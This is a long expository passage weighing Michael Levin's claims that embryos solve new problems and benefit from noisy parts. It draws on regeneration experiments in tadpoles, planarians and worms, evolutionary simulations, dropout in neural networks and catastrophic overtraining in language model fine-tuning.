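In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed a pump that moves protons across cell membranes in frog embryos. The tadpoles developed misshapen faces. Over the following weeks the jaws and the arches that support the gills became more normal in shape and position, and some structures took routes they never take in normal tadpoles. Vandenberg and colleagues proposed that each structure somehow measures its position relative to its neighbours. Shreesha and Levin later wrote that tadpoles with scrambled faces become largely normal frogs.

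How many tadpoles recover depends heavily on the kind of damage. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues damaged faces in four ways. They stained the cartilage at stage 45, when tadpoles start to feed, and again by stage 49, some days later.

| Treatment | What they counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
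| Thioridazine, an antipsychotic drug | Severe malformation | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe malformation | 24% | 12% |
| Blocking a step in cartilage formation | Any malformation | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, a drug that acts on adrenaline receptors | Severe malformation or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |

Staining kills the animal, so the percentages compare different tadpoles, and they would also improve if the worst cases died. Deaths probably don't explain the thioridazine result, because if no cartilage had improved, about 54 of every 60 severely affected tadpoles would have had to die while all the others lived. Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles, and most of those with misshapen eyes matched the controls by stage 50. Some corrected one eye but not the other, which is odd if the animal is comparing its whole face with a stored plan.

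The drug that did lasting harm often left cartilage missing altogether. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing cartilage but not make new cartilage, and the swapping rule has the same limit.

Missing parts do not explain every failure, however. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin in groups of 24 to 30 tadpoles from a single batch. The thioridazine tadpoles' eyes and mouths had become normal by stage 49, and their jaw muscles improved even where the cartilage beneath them did not. Ivermectin left the cartilages present but squeezed together. The mouth then grew narrower, and one jaw cartilage got worse in every animal. Both drugs are equally foreign to frogs, so the drug's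 novelty did not determine which faces recovered.

The activity of *mmp1*, a gene for an enzyme that digests the material between cells, rose sharply in the tadpoles that recovered but hardly at all in the ivermectin tadpoles. The recovering tadpoles had too many nerve branches in the head, and the ivermectin tadpoles had too few. Ivermectin can also cause its defects at a later stage of development, so it may harm different cells. These are correlations, and Jones and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing the nerves or the enzyme stops recovery.

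The mechanists think tadpoles remodel their cartilage by a routine that happens to correct many kinds of error. Pinet and colleagues cite a study that supports this, in which the faces of undisturbed tadpoles also became more alike before metamorphosis. If so, drug-damaged faces are extreme cases of the variation that tadpoles in every generation have to reduce. But nobody has found the signal that starts the remodelling of a misplaced jaw or stops it at the right place. Vandenberg's proposal about measuring positions remains a reasonable guess at what to look for.

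Ordinary physical disturbance can also cause lasting damage. In *Low Frequency Vibrations Induce Malformations in Two Aquatic Species*, *Xenopus* embryos vibrated from the one-cell stage until the neural tube was closing often had bent tails at stage 45.

### Heads that grow back in barium

Barium ions block many of the channels through which potassium leaves a cell, which upsets the voltage across the cell's membrane. In *Regenerative adaptation to electrochemical perturbation in planaria* (2019), Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues put planarians in a barium solution, and the worms' heads disintegrated. The worms stayed in the solution and grew new heads that barium did not harm. In the new heads, the activity had changed for several genes that code for ion-moving proteins, including one for a potassium channel that barium does not block.

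Levin often uses this case because the worms appear to have picked a few useful genes out of tens of thousands without having met the problem before. The barium concentration was unusual, at thousands of times the level in most rivers. Its effect inside the cell is less unusual, since potassium-rich water also disturbs membrane voltage and some natural toxins block potassium channels. If cells inherited a tendency to make more of the other channels and pumps when their voltage is disturbed, barium would trigger it.

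The 2019 study pooled the RNA of 25 worms in each sample, which would hide any differences between individuals. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, therefore repeated it with 50 genetically identical worms, each alone in a dish. Some died, but most lost their heads and grew new ones. After 23 days Kapsetaki and colleagues measured gene activity separately in 12 of the regrown worms and compared them with six intact worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in clean water. The 2019 study had no worms regrown in clean water for comparison, so some of the changes attributed to barium, such as the increase in one ion channel, may have come from regrowth.

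Barium-adapted worms differed from intact ones in 132 genes, about 0.3% of those measured, and 90 of these were not among the genes that differed after ordinary regrowth. Ten of the 12 worms shared one pattern of gene activity and two shared another, though the second pattern may not be a real category because only two worms showed it. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data do not fit individual worms finding many different solutions. Living in a group also had little effect, since worms kept in groups of 30 differed consistently from solitary ones in only two transcripts.

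An inherited response would produce this agreement among the worms, but so could independent problem-solving if the problem has only one good answer. An intermediate possibility is that each worm may solve the new problem by trial and error among its cells. Cells vary by chance in which channels they make, and in a barium solution those that happen to make the right ones would survive and multiply. Testing this would require following a single worm's cells over time, but the method destroys the worm. Kapsetaki and colleagues also sampled only fully regenerated worms, so nobody knows whether the worms that died had tried the same response.

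### Eyes on tails

The least familiar arrangement in this group is an eye on a tail. In 2013 Douglas Blackiston and Levin moved eye buds from frog embryos to the tails of others and removed the recipients' own eyes. Some of the tadpoles learned to respond to coloured light. Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017), in *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, repeated this but gave each tadpole a mild electric shock whenever it entered a red area, then tested whether it avoided red after a rest. Of the normal tadpoles, 76% learned, compared with 5% of blind tadpoles without a transplanted eye and 11% of the 43 blind tadpoles with an eye on the tail. The difference between the two blind groups could easily have arisen by chance.

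The result improved with zolmitriptan, a migraine drug that acts on serotonin receptors and made the transplanted eyes send out many more nerve fibres. Among tadpoles whose grafts responded to the drug, eight of 24 learned, but only 40% of treated grafts responded. If the remaining tadpoles had learned no more often than blind ones, about 16% of all treated tadpoles would have learned. Treated animals also followed moving patterns better, which suggests that they could see more than the colour of the light.

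*Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* points out that eyeless tadpoles may still sense light, possibly through the pineal gland on top of the brain. The blind group is therefore an essential comparison, and its poor score suggests that such light sensing contributed little to the learning.

No frog ancestor had a nervous system with this layout, and Levin stresses that the tadpoles needed no evolutionary adaptation to use it. But little of the development was new, because the transplanted tissue was already on its way to becoming an eye, and it became one. In 20 animals that the researchers examined, none of the eye's fibres reached the brain, so any signal must have travelled through other nerves, perhaps in the spinal cord, which already carries touch from the tail. The brain then had to connect an unfamiliar signal with a shock, and tadpoles had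 already evolved the ability to learn such connections. The experiment is good evidence that an evolved general ability can handle a new input. It is weaker evidence that development can, and the improvement depended on a drug that the experimenters chose. The explanation also does not account for how information about patterns gets through such an indirect route.

The nervous system can also fail to adjust fully to a much smaller change. When experimenters removed one eye bud from each of 83 frog embryos, 54 grew the eye back, seven came out deformed and 22 had a single eye. Nerve fibres from the remaining eye took faulty routes on both sides of the brain, and *Bilateral Retinofugal Pathfinding Impairments Limit Behavioral Compensation in Near-Congenital One-Eyed Xenopus laevis* concludes that this limited how well the animals could compensate.

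### Where repair stops

*C. elegans* is the clearest limit on any general claim that embryos can solve new problems. In the early 1980s John Sulston and colleagues killed single cells in worm embryos with a laser. In most cases no other cell took over, and the animal lacked the parts that the dead cell would have produced. Among the exceptions is a pair of cells in the developing womb. In each worm, one of them becomes the "anchor cell", which organises the opening for laying eggs. Chance determines which one, but if an experimenter kills either, the other always becomes the anchor cell. This replacement occurs because the two cells already signal to each other in normal development.

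The molecules in a worm are no steadier than those in a frog, yet worms have survived without much ability to replace lost cells. Unreliable parts therefore do not force every lineage to develop flexible repair. A worm produces about 300 offspring in a few days, so its lineage can survive the loss of a damaged one. Levin's ratchet is consistent with this, since it has supposedly run least far in *C. elegans*. But the premise that living material changes then cannot by itself explain why some embryos repair themselves.

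Closely related planarians differ in how well they regenerate. Shreesha and Levin write that every planarian fragment regenerates a perfect worm. That is nearly right for one species, *Dugesia japonica*. In *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits*, surgery alone caused no head-to-tail errors in more than 1,000 cut pieces, but praziquantel, a drug against parasitic worms, made such pieces grow a head at each end. Sluys and Stocchino (2017) point out in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* that two-headed planarians also appear spontaneously in laboratory stocks. Some other species cannot regrow a head from the rear part of the body. In 2013 biologists restored this ability in several of them by reducing the activity of a single gene that passes on the signal for "tail". This fits a circuit with one wrong setting better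 than a flexible problem-solver, which should not need such help.

The ability to regenerate also changes with age. Frog tadpoles can regrow a lost tail, except during a few days early in development. They can also regrow legs until around metamorphosis, but an adult frog grows at most a spike of cartilage. A mouse that loses the tip of its heart on its first day of life can repair it, but a mouse injured a week later forms a scar instead. The genome and the injury are the same at both ages, but the state of the cells is different, so repair depends on mechanisms that an animal can switch off.

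### The embryos that drop out of the count

About one baby in 33 in the United States is born with a birth defect, according to an official estimate that Jones and colleagues cite. The remaining 97% overstates how reliable human development is, because it leaves out embryos that died before birth. In 2016 the physiologist Gavin Jarvis reviewed the evidence on natural conceptions and concluded that 40–60% of human embryos die between fertilisation and birth, rejecting the widespread figures of 70% or more as exaggerated. Allen Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 40–50% die before they implant in the womb. An earlier study by Wilcox had found that 31% of pregnancies end after implantation. Together, the two figures would put the total loss at about 59–66%. The estimates differ because nobody can observe the earliest losses directly.

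These deaths could account for much of the apparent reliability. Let p be the fraction of embryos that develop correctly and s the fraction of the others that survive to birth. The fraction of babies without a defect is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · s).

If p = 0.5 and s = 0.03, the result is 0.97, close to the observed figure. A process that failed half the time would appear 97% reliable if 97% of its failures died unseen.

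This is the most that early death could explain, because some embryos die for reasons unrelated to their form, such as a problem in the womb. About half of early miscarriages involve the wrong number of chromosomes. An embryo with this error in all its cells has no normal cells to rebuild from. These deaths therefore show a type of damage that embryos cannot repair, but they provide little evidence about how well embryos correct misplaced cells or weak signals.

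The loss of failed embryos also cannot explain regularity that biologists observe before those embryos are lost. Gregor and colleagues measured gene activity in fly embryos two to three hours old, and Pinet and colleagues watched the same tadpoles before and after their faces improved. Selection among embryos explains low rates of defects at birth better than it explains these results. Still, researchers who describe the reliability of development should count failures from fertilisation onward, and those who study repair should report how many animals died.

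### The dispute over goals

Critics of Levin's vocabulary object that it credits cells with something they do not have. In a 2025 essay, Levin reports that some molecular biologists regard these views as an extreme form of animism, the belief that everything has a spirit (Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*). The published objections are older and more specific. Cyberneticists had defined purpose as behaviour that feedback guides towards an object. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that people search for things that do not exist, and such things cannot send feedback. In 2018 another philosopher, Fred Adams, argued that cognition requires more than information processing, because it also needs states that represent something and can misrepresent it.

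Levin replies that both sides wrongly assume there is one correct description of what a living thing is. For Levin, calling a cell a machine or saying that it has goals is "a proposed protocol for effectively interacting with the system". Treating the body as a mechanical object is right for a surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin (2024) judges a vocabulary by whether it leads to new discoveries, and places systems on a scale according to which ways of influencing them work. Some can be changed only by rewiring, some have a target that an engineer can reset, and others can be trained or reasoned with. Only experiments can show where a system belongs on the scale.

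This answers the charge of animism fairly well, and the vocabulary led to the work on tadpole faces and tail eyes. But if "goal" and "problem" are tools, they can be useful or useless but not true or false, and success with them does not show that embryos do something that feedback circuits cannot. Levin takes his definition of intelligence from the psychologist William James: the ability to reach the same goal by different means. By that standard the fly embryo, which can place its abdominal segments with any of three maternal signals, is intelligent, and so is a house with both a boiler and a fireplace. Most of the repairs in this section would put embryos at the second point on Levin's scale, among systems that restore a target state. The advice that engineers should copy the embryo's improvisation depends on embryos being further along that scale.

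### An experiment that could decide

The experiment closest to a fair test was done in flies. In 2012 Shay Stern, Yoav Soen and colleagues gave flies a gene that protects cells against a toxic antibiotic, but attached it to control sequences active only in certain tissues. When the larvae ate the antibiotic, some tissues were protected and others were not, a pattern of poisoning that no wild fly can have encountered. In a range of cases the larvae developed differently and tolerated a dose that would otherwise have killed them. The response came partly from reduced activity of genes that normally silence other developmental genes, and some of the changes appeared in offspring that had never been exposed to the antibiotic. It is not clear whether the larvae found a response suited to their particular problem or whether poisoning loosens gene control in general, which sometimes helps.

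A larger version could tell these apart. The experimenters would make perhaps 40 lines of flies, attaching the protective gene to a different, randomly chosen control sequence in each. Each line would have a twin with a disabled copy of the gene, which cells would still copy into RNA but which would give no protection. Both would eat a dose low enough for most unprotected larvae to survive, and the experimenters would count every egg so that they would not mistake deaths for adaptation.

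If flies have only an inherited response to poison, it should switch on the same control sequences in both twins. Suppose it switches on six of the 40. The protective gene's RNA would then rise in those six lines, equally in both twins or somewhat more in the unprotected ones, which are under greater stress, and stay flat in the other 34. If embryos can find solutions to new problems, the RNA should also rise in many of the 34, but only in the twins where the gene works, because switching it on makes no difference to the cell otherwise. Filming the tissues would show whether individual cells change their activity or whether a few cells survive and replace the rest. Repeating the experiment in frogs and *C. elegans* would also test Levin's ratchet, which predicts a large extra rise in frogs and a small one or none in the worm.

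## Does noise in the parts produce robust and general solutions?

Levin claims that embryos cope so well with unreliable parts partly because the parts are unreliable, which would mean that engineers lose a benefit when they keep their parts steady. Biologists can't breed one line of frogs with steady molecules and another with unsteady ones, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which a researcher can turn the noise off and run evolution again. Mutation changes the parts between generations, chance disturbs them while a body grows, and the environment that determines which bodies survive also fluctuates. These kinds of noise may have different effects, so a result about mutation may not hold for noise during growth.

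### Networks that only have to settle

Waddington thought canalisation evolved because selection favours a particular body, and so favours whatever keeps development on course towards it. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, tested whether evolution needs the particular body at all. Their simulated embryo is a network of ten genes whose activities run from −1 (off) to +1 (on). At each step

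sᵢ(t+1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t)),

or s(t+1) = f(W·s(t)) for short. Here sⱼ is the activity of gene j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its effect on gene i, and f is a steep curve that turns nearly any positive total into +1 and nearly any negative total into −1. The table of strengths, W, is the embryo's genotype. An embryo whose genes reach a steady pattern within 100 steps has developed, and one whose genes keep switching dies.

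A two-gene example shows what selection can do with this rule. Suppose both genes start on, gene 2 copies gene 1 (w₂₁ = 1), and gene 2 activates gene 1 (w₁₂ = 0.8). Gene 1 also activates itself, weakly in network A (w₁₁ = 0.2) and strongly in network B (w₁₁ = 1.5), so it receives a total input of 1.0 in A and 2.3 in B. Both totals are positive, so both genes stay on in both networks, and the adults are identical.

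A mutation now changes w₁₂ from 0.8 to −1, so that gene 2 represses gene 1. In B, gene 1 receives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and stays on. In A, it receives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and switches off. Gene 2 switches off a step later, which lifts the repression, so gene 1 comes back on. Gene 2 then comes back on too, and the cycle repeats forever, so A's offspring dies while B's survives.

A mutation in the simulation replaces one connection with a random number from the standard normal distribution. Averaged over the three connections here, 62% of A's mutants settle, compared with 91% of B's. Both genes stay on in 62% of A's mutants and 74% of B's. B will therefore come to dominate a mixed population, and the population's usual pattern will become harder to disturb, although selection never favoured that pattern over any other.

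The full simulation started with 500 copies of one random network and ran for 400 generations. Offspring took each gene's incoming connections from one parent or the other, and about one in ten had a new mutation. Siegal and Bergman measured how far the settled pattern moved, on average, after a single mutation. This sensitivity fell equally quickly whether selection for the founder's pattern was strong or weak. It still fell when offspring only had to settle into some pattern, even though the patterns then drifted far from the founder's. Sensitivity also fell in a last control, where each pair of parents could keep trying until one offspring settled, so that parents with many failures no longer left fewer young.

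Noise in the parts partly explains the robustness here. Networks A and B perform equally well until a mutation occurs, so selection would favor neither if genes never changed. But the only noise is mutation. Each network follows a fixed rule as the embryo grows, and B is robust because of its strong self-activation, the kind of specific feature that the mechanists describe. As in the simulated tissues of Devlin and colleagues, protection appeared without selection for the outcome it protects.

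Denser networks gained more robustness. In those with 75% of possible connections, the share of mutations that left an embryo able to settle rose from 73% to 95% over the 400 generations, although dense networks had no advantage at the start. This would fit Frank's expectation that richer regulation helps. However, *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* reports that connection density had only limited effects in a similar model with six genes, two of them under direct selection. Biologists have not agreed on the origin of canalisation. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* lists direct selection for robustness, selection for rapid adaptation, and the chemistry of gene regulation as possible causes, and allows that all three may contribute.

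### Fluctuating conditions and costly connections

A network that always returns to one pattern is robust, but it doesn't help if conditions change to favour another. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) studied generality by simulating insect-like bodies with four parts, such as antennae and wings, each of which could take two forms. Eight of the possible combinations counted as useful bodies. Selection favoured three of these in turn, and the other five were the targets in environments that the lineage had never met.

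The genotype consisted of each gene's starting activity and a table of connections between genes, which mutated far more slowly than the starting activities. To find out what the connections encoded, Kouvaris and colleagues developed 5,000 random starting states through the evolved network and counted how often each adult body appeared. The training error was the difference between this mixture and the three past targets, and the test error was the difference between it and all eight members of the family.

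The bodies the network produced depended on how fast the environment changed. When the target changed every two generations, the network settled on a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At 40,000 generations it produced all three, and occasionally three members of the family that selection had never favoured. No speed produced the whole family. When the target changed every 20,000 generations, the training error fell throughout the run, while the test error fell and then rose, so the simulated embryo was overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense.

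Kouvaris and colleagues then tried remedies from machine learning. Two of them charged the embryo for its connections:

fitness = benefit − λ · cost,

where λ sets how heavy the charge is. The cost was the average of either the squared strengths or the plain strengths, ignoring sign. Engineers call these L2 and L1 regularisation.

The difference between the two penalties is easier to see in a single connection. Suppose past environments alone would favour a strength v, and any other strength w loses fitness of ½(w − v)². A penalty of ½λw² makes the best strength v/(1 + λ). A penalty of λ|w| makes it v − λ, or zero if v is smaller than λ. Two genes within the same wing always agree, so v = 1. Two genes in different parts might, by chance, agree in two of the three past environments and disagree in the third, so v = ⅓. With λ = 0.4, the squared penalty gives strengths of 0.71 and 0.24, shrinking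 both connections by the same factor. The absolute-value penalty gives 0.6 and 0, which removes the chance connection and keeps the one within the wing.

The simulation behaved much like this. With the squared penalty, the test error stopped rising but did not fall, as it would with early stopping. With the unsquared penalty, the error fell to zero and the network produced all eight bodies, including one that it could not make under any other treatment. When the penalty was too heavy, the network learned nothing.

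The remaining remedy was noise. In each generation a small random amount altered the body that selection favoured. The test error improved somewhat, but it rose again later, so the noise had only delayed the overfitting. Engineers use a similar method. If a model predicts y as w·x, and the input x carries random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

(y − w·x)² + σ²·w²,

which is the same as a charge on the square of the connection. The match with the simulation is looser, because there the noise was in the target of selection. Noise that averages zero cancels out over enough generations, which is probably why the lineage fitted its past in the end.

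On this evidence, noise is a weak substitute for a penalty on connections. The penalty also had an advantage that real environments may not offer, because the family consisted of independent parts and a sparse network suits such a family. The noise was in the surroundings rather than the cells, so the experiment shows that a fluctuating environment can help a lineage generalise a little, but not that unreliable molecules can.

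### Cells that tidy up after their genes

Unreliable cells are more central to Shreesha and Levin's *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* (2023). The paper develops their model of an embryo as a row of 50 numbered cells that swap places with their neighbours. Each embryo could make a fixed number of swaps, called its competency level, and passed on the order its cells had before swapping. The best tenth of each population of 100 reproduced.

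The best adult took 250 generations to reach perfect order when embryos were allowed no swaps, and 93, 37 and 5 generations when they were allowed 20, 100 and 400. But competent embryos failed to take over a mixed population when they made up 2.5% of it, even with 95 swaps each.

Shreesha and Levin then let the allowance evolve from a starting value of 15 or less. It rose to around 470, out of a maximum of 500. The inherited order stopped improving and settled at a score of 52%, compared with 50% for a random order. Within about 20 generations, the quality of an embryo's inherited order no longer correlated with the quality of the adult. Selection had shifted from the inherited order to the cells' ability to correct it, which is the ratchet that Levin proposes.

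The order of events only partly supports the claim that unreliability produces competence. Disordered rows gave the first swaps their advantage, but after that the effect ran mostly the other way, because the genes stayed disordered once the cells could repair the result. The model had no noise during development, and Shreesha and Levin wrote the swapping rule themselves, so only the amount of swapping evolved.

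A small fitness penalty reversed the ratchet. Each swap in the allowance reduced fitness by 0.0001, so an embryo with 470 swaps lost about 5%. Over 3,000 generations the inherited order kept improving and the allowance fell, until the genes produced nearly all of the final order. Biologists call this shift from flexible correction to inherited structure the Baldwin effect. Shreesha and Levin point out that nobody has measured how much of a burden such competence places on a living cell. The burden may be almost zero if cells already need the machinery for other reasons. Until someone measures it, the model can't be used to predict which way real lineages should evolve.

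### Noise while the body grows

In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) added noise to the individual cells of a simulated embryo, as Levin's argument requires. The embryo was a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network and see only their neighbours. Its 64 cells had to form a Czech flag in 25 steps, with random noise disturbing each cell at every step. The genome consisted of 256 numbers that set the cells' starting states and fewer than 200 weights for the network that updated those states.

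Each cell's network proposed a change at each step, and the cell carried it out with probability P. At P = 0 the cells did nothing, so the genome could only list the colours of the flag, which is a direct encoding. At P = 1 the cells carried out every proposed change. Hartl and colleagues ran evolution 75 times, for up to 2,000 generations, at each combination of P and noise.

If nothing corrects it, noise of size ξ accumulates as a random walk, and over 25 steps it typically moves a state by ξ·√25, or 5ξ. The states could range only from −3 to 3. Ignoring the limits at either end of that range, noise of 0.125 moves a state by about 0.6, which a strong starting colour can survive, but noise of 0.5 moves it by about 2.5 and will often change the colour. If a cell instead undoes half its error at every step, the typical error stays below about 1.15ξ however long the process lasts. But no cell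 has a copy of the flag, so each has to work out its error from its neighbours.

With little or no noise, direct encoding produced a correct flag fastest. At noise levels of 0.375 and 0.5, it never succeeded within 2,000 generations. The best value of P was 25% at a noise level of 0.125 and 50% from 0.25 upwards, but never 100%. Hartl and colleagues suspect that cells with untrained networks wreck good starting states before evolution can use them if the cells act at every step.

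When P could evolve too, most lineages without noise lost competence, while those with heavy noise evolved it to the maximum. This is the best support for Levin among the four simulations, because it shows that unreliable parts can cause corrective cells to evolve. It also limits the claim, because a plain list of the parts is enough if the parts are steady enough.

Noise favored cells that correct errors, but at least one lineage evolved such cells without it. A few lineages that evolved with no noise kept their cells fully active, apparently by an accident of their early history. When Hartl and colleagues exposed one of these to noise of 0.25, it held the flag perfectly for at least 25 steps. Selection had rewarded embryos for keeping the flag once they had formed it, and this may have been enough to make the flag a state that the cells return to.

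The results on new tasks don't show that noise made the cells more general. Embryos that had highly active cells and could already make the Czech flag learned related flags in about 20 generations or fewer, whereas evolving the Czech flag from a random start took well over 100. The fair comparison would be with evolving the new flags from a random start, since some of them have only one or two colours. Embryos with passive cells are a better control, and embryos with active cells did adapt faster than those, but this is a benefit of the cells' competence.

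### Switching units off on purpose

Engineers have added noise to the parts of networks for more than a decade. The best-known method is dropout, presented as a remedy for overfitting in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014). For each training example, the computer switches off randomly chosen units, typically half of those in the middle layers. After training, all the units stay on, and the computer scales down their weights to compensate.

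Srivastava and colleagues took the idea for dropout from a theory about the advantage of sexual reproduction. An asexual parent can pass on a set of genes that work well together, whereas sexual reproduction breaks such sets up. According to the theory, this helps because a gene that can't rely on particular partners has to be useful alongside almost any others. Dropout puts the units of a network in the same position. Srivastava and colleagues also argue by analogy that ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to do some damage than one that needs fifty people to play their parts.

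The algebra is simple for a single output. If each input xᵢ survives with probability p, the expected squared error is

(y − p·Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p(1 − p)·Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Suppose the right answer is 1, every input is 1, and p is ½. A network that relies on one input with a weight of 2 is right on average, but the second term adds an error of 1. A network that uses ten inputs with a weight of 0.2 each is also right on average, and the added error is only 0.1. The second term is again a penalty on squared weights, so training moves towards the network that doesn't depend on any single part.

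On a standard test with handwritten digits, the error fell from 1.60% without dropout to 1.35% with it, although the network with dropout was also larger. With further refinements, a network with more than 65 million weights reached 0.95% after training on 60,000 images, about a thousand weights per image. The analogy with sex is less well supported. Siegal and Bergman report that in Andreas Wagner's earlier version of their gene network model, robustness evolved about equally well with and without the mixing of parents' genes.

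Dropout has largely disappeared from the pre-training of large language models. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained language models of up to 1.4 billion weights with a single pass through the text and dropout rates of 0, 10% or 30%. The models without dropout did better on every measure, including predicting text, recognising grammatical sentences and answering questions. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the models worse. A network that sees each passage once gains nothing by memorising it, so dropout prevents little overfitting and still interferes with learning. Liu and colleagues kept dropout for fine-tuning, which went through a smaller set of examples several times. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) also attributes the decline of dropout to the abundance of data, and uses dropout only as a convenient source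 of randomness.

Dropout can still save computation if it skips whole layers. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) skipped layers of language models at random during pre-training. A constant rate of 20% raised the error on new text by about 3% in models with 271 to 906 million weights. A rate that started higher and fell to zero by the end of training did less harm. With a falling rate that saved only 5% of the computation, the largest of these models did as well as one trained without dropout.

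In return, the models could work with some of their layers missing. An ordinary model got much worse when stopped even one layer early, while a model trained with dropout got only slightly worse when stopped several layers early. The benefit lasted even when layer skipping was phased out before training ended.

The models were robust mainly to the kind of failure they had been trained with. A model trained with every other layer skipped worked well with scattered gaps but was no better at stopping early. A model trained with later layers skipped more often was good at stopping early but worked less well with scattered gaps. This looks more like the mechanists' picture, in which every protection covers certain disturbances, than like a general ability to manage with whatever parts remain.

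### When noise helps and when it only degrades

Noise improves a system only while selection or training is still changing it. Once the weights of a network or the genes of an embryo are fixed, further noise is only a disturbance to withstand. Levin's argument doesn't account for this difference. Unreliable parts can make a lineage robust over many generations, because embryos that cannot tolerate them die, but it doesn't follow that they make any single embryo inventive. An embryo could gain from its own noise only if something inside it selected among the results, as may happen among the cells of a planarian in barium.

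Whether noise helps also depends on the number of different examples. A lineage may spend millions of generations in a handful of environments, which is like training a network for many passes over very few examples. Noise helps there by making coincidences in those examples harder to memorise. Pre-training a language model on fresh text carries little risk of such memorisation. Embryos are therefore a weak reason to add noise to pre-training, and a somewhat better reason to add it to later stages of training that repeat a small set of tasks.

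None of the four simulations tested whether noise in growing cells leads to solutions that work in new environments. Kouvaris and colleagues tested unseen environments without noise in the cells, while Hartl and colleagues used noisy cells but evolved each embryo for a single flag. It would be fairly easy to combine the two by evolving grids of cells on three targets from a family of eight, at several levels of developmental noise, and then measuring how often the cells form the other five. Some of the grids should also have a fitness penalty for connections. If Levin is right, moderate noise should improve the results on the unseen targets even in grids without the penalty. If noise only makes cells tolerate noise, they should form the three familiar patterns more reliably but do no better on the other five.

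## Are trained networks tied to their training history?

Levin's advice to engineers assumes that trained networks have a fault that embryos lack. Overfitting is a weak candidate for this fault in the pre-training of language models, which rarely repeats a text, but a stronger one in later stages of training. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on 100,000 solved maths problems for between one and 32 passes. Its accuracy on new maths problems rose until about eight passes and then levelled off, so it did not overfit in the statistical sense. But its accuracy on questions about code, logic, tables and common sense peaked after two to four passes and then declined, which tests on new maths problems alone would not have shown.

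### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

Longer pre-training made OLMo-1B perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. Once fine-tuned, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was only about as good as a copy pre-trained on half as many. The harm depended on the new task. When they taught the same copies to answer questions about pictures, those with more pre-training answered better but lost more of their ability to reason about everyday physical situations.

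They also worked out the mathematics for a very simple network, which has two layers of weights and learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² from the error. It also gives later changes something to damage. If random noise of variance γ² then hits every weight of a network with d inputs and d outputs, the new pattern adds 2dγ²σ to the error. The net change in the error is

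(2dγ² − σ) · σ,

so learning the pattern helps only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A pattern of strength 1 lowers the final error by 0.5, but one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, although it would have lowered the error by 0.09 if nobody had disturbed the weights. Late in training only weak patterns remain, so the network keeps improving until someone changes it.

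Other groups have found similar effects. Qi and colleagues pre-trained models with a billion weights on 20 to 320 billion tokens and gave them all the same later training. The models answered each maths problem 16 times, and the majority answer was right about 8% of the time after 20 billion tokens, 14% after 80 billion and 16% after 320 billion. For models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the majority answer on other subjects fell from 31.6% at 160 billion tokens to 29.9% at 320 billion. This decline was small and did not appear on every measure, since the accuracy of their single most likely answer was almost unchanged (28.2% and 28.3%). *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pre-training makes fine-tuning less stable in language models, but more stable in small image-recognition networks.

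Researchers disagree about the cause. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an approximation that holds for small changes to the weights. The loss that fine-tuning adds on the original text is about

½ · κ · |Δ|²,

where |Δ| is how far the weights move and κ, the curvature or sharpness, is how steeply the loss curves upwards in that direction. A network in a narrow valley loses more from the same step than a network in a wide one. The disagreement is about why κ grows.

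Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the learning rate, which engineers usually lower towards the end of pre-training. Suppose the loss near the bottom of a valley is ½κw², where κ is the curvature and w is the distance from the bottom. With a learning rate of η, one training step changes w to (1 − ηκ)·w, which is closer to the bottom only if κ is less than 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore keeps training out of valleys with a curvature above 20, and a rate of 0.01 raises the limit to 200. Real language models use more complicated training methods, but the measurements fit this explanation. In two models whose engineers held the learning rate steady and lowered it only at the end, sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose rapidly. In one of them, the three-billion-weight SmolLM3, the forgetting caused by fine-tuning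 jumped at the same time.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate also cannot be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues trained a separate small model for each length of pre-training, lowered the learning rate to zero every time, and still found that the longer-trained models forgot more. But the learning rate seems to matter. Watts and colleagues, who include members of Springer's group, varied the schedule directly in models with 60 million weights. Models performed best after fine-tuning when the learning rate declined over only the last 5% of training, the shortest period tested, whereas a decline over the last 20% gave the best models before fine-tuning.

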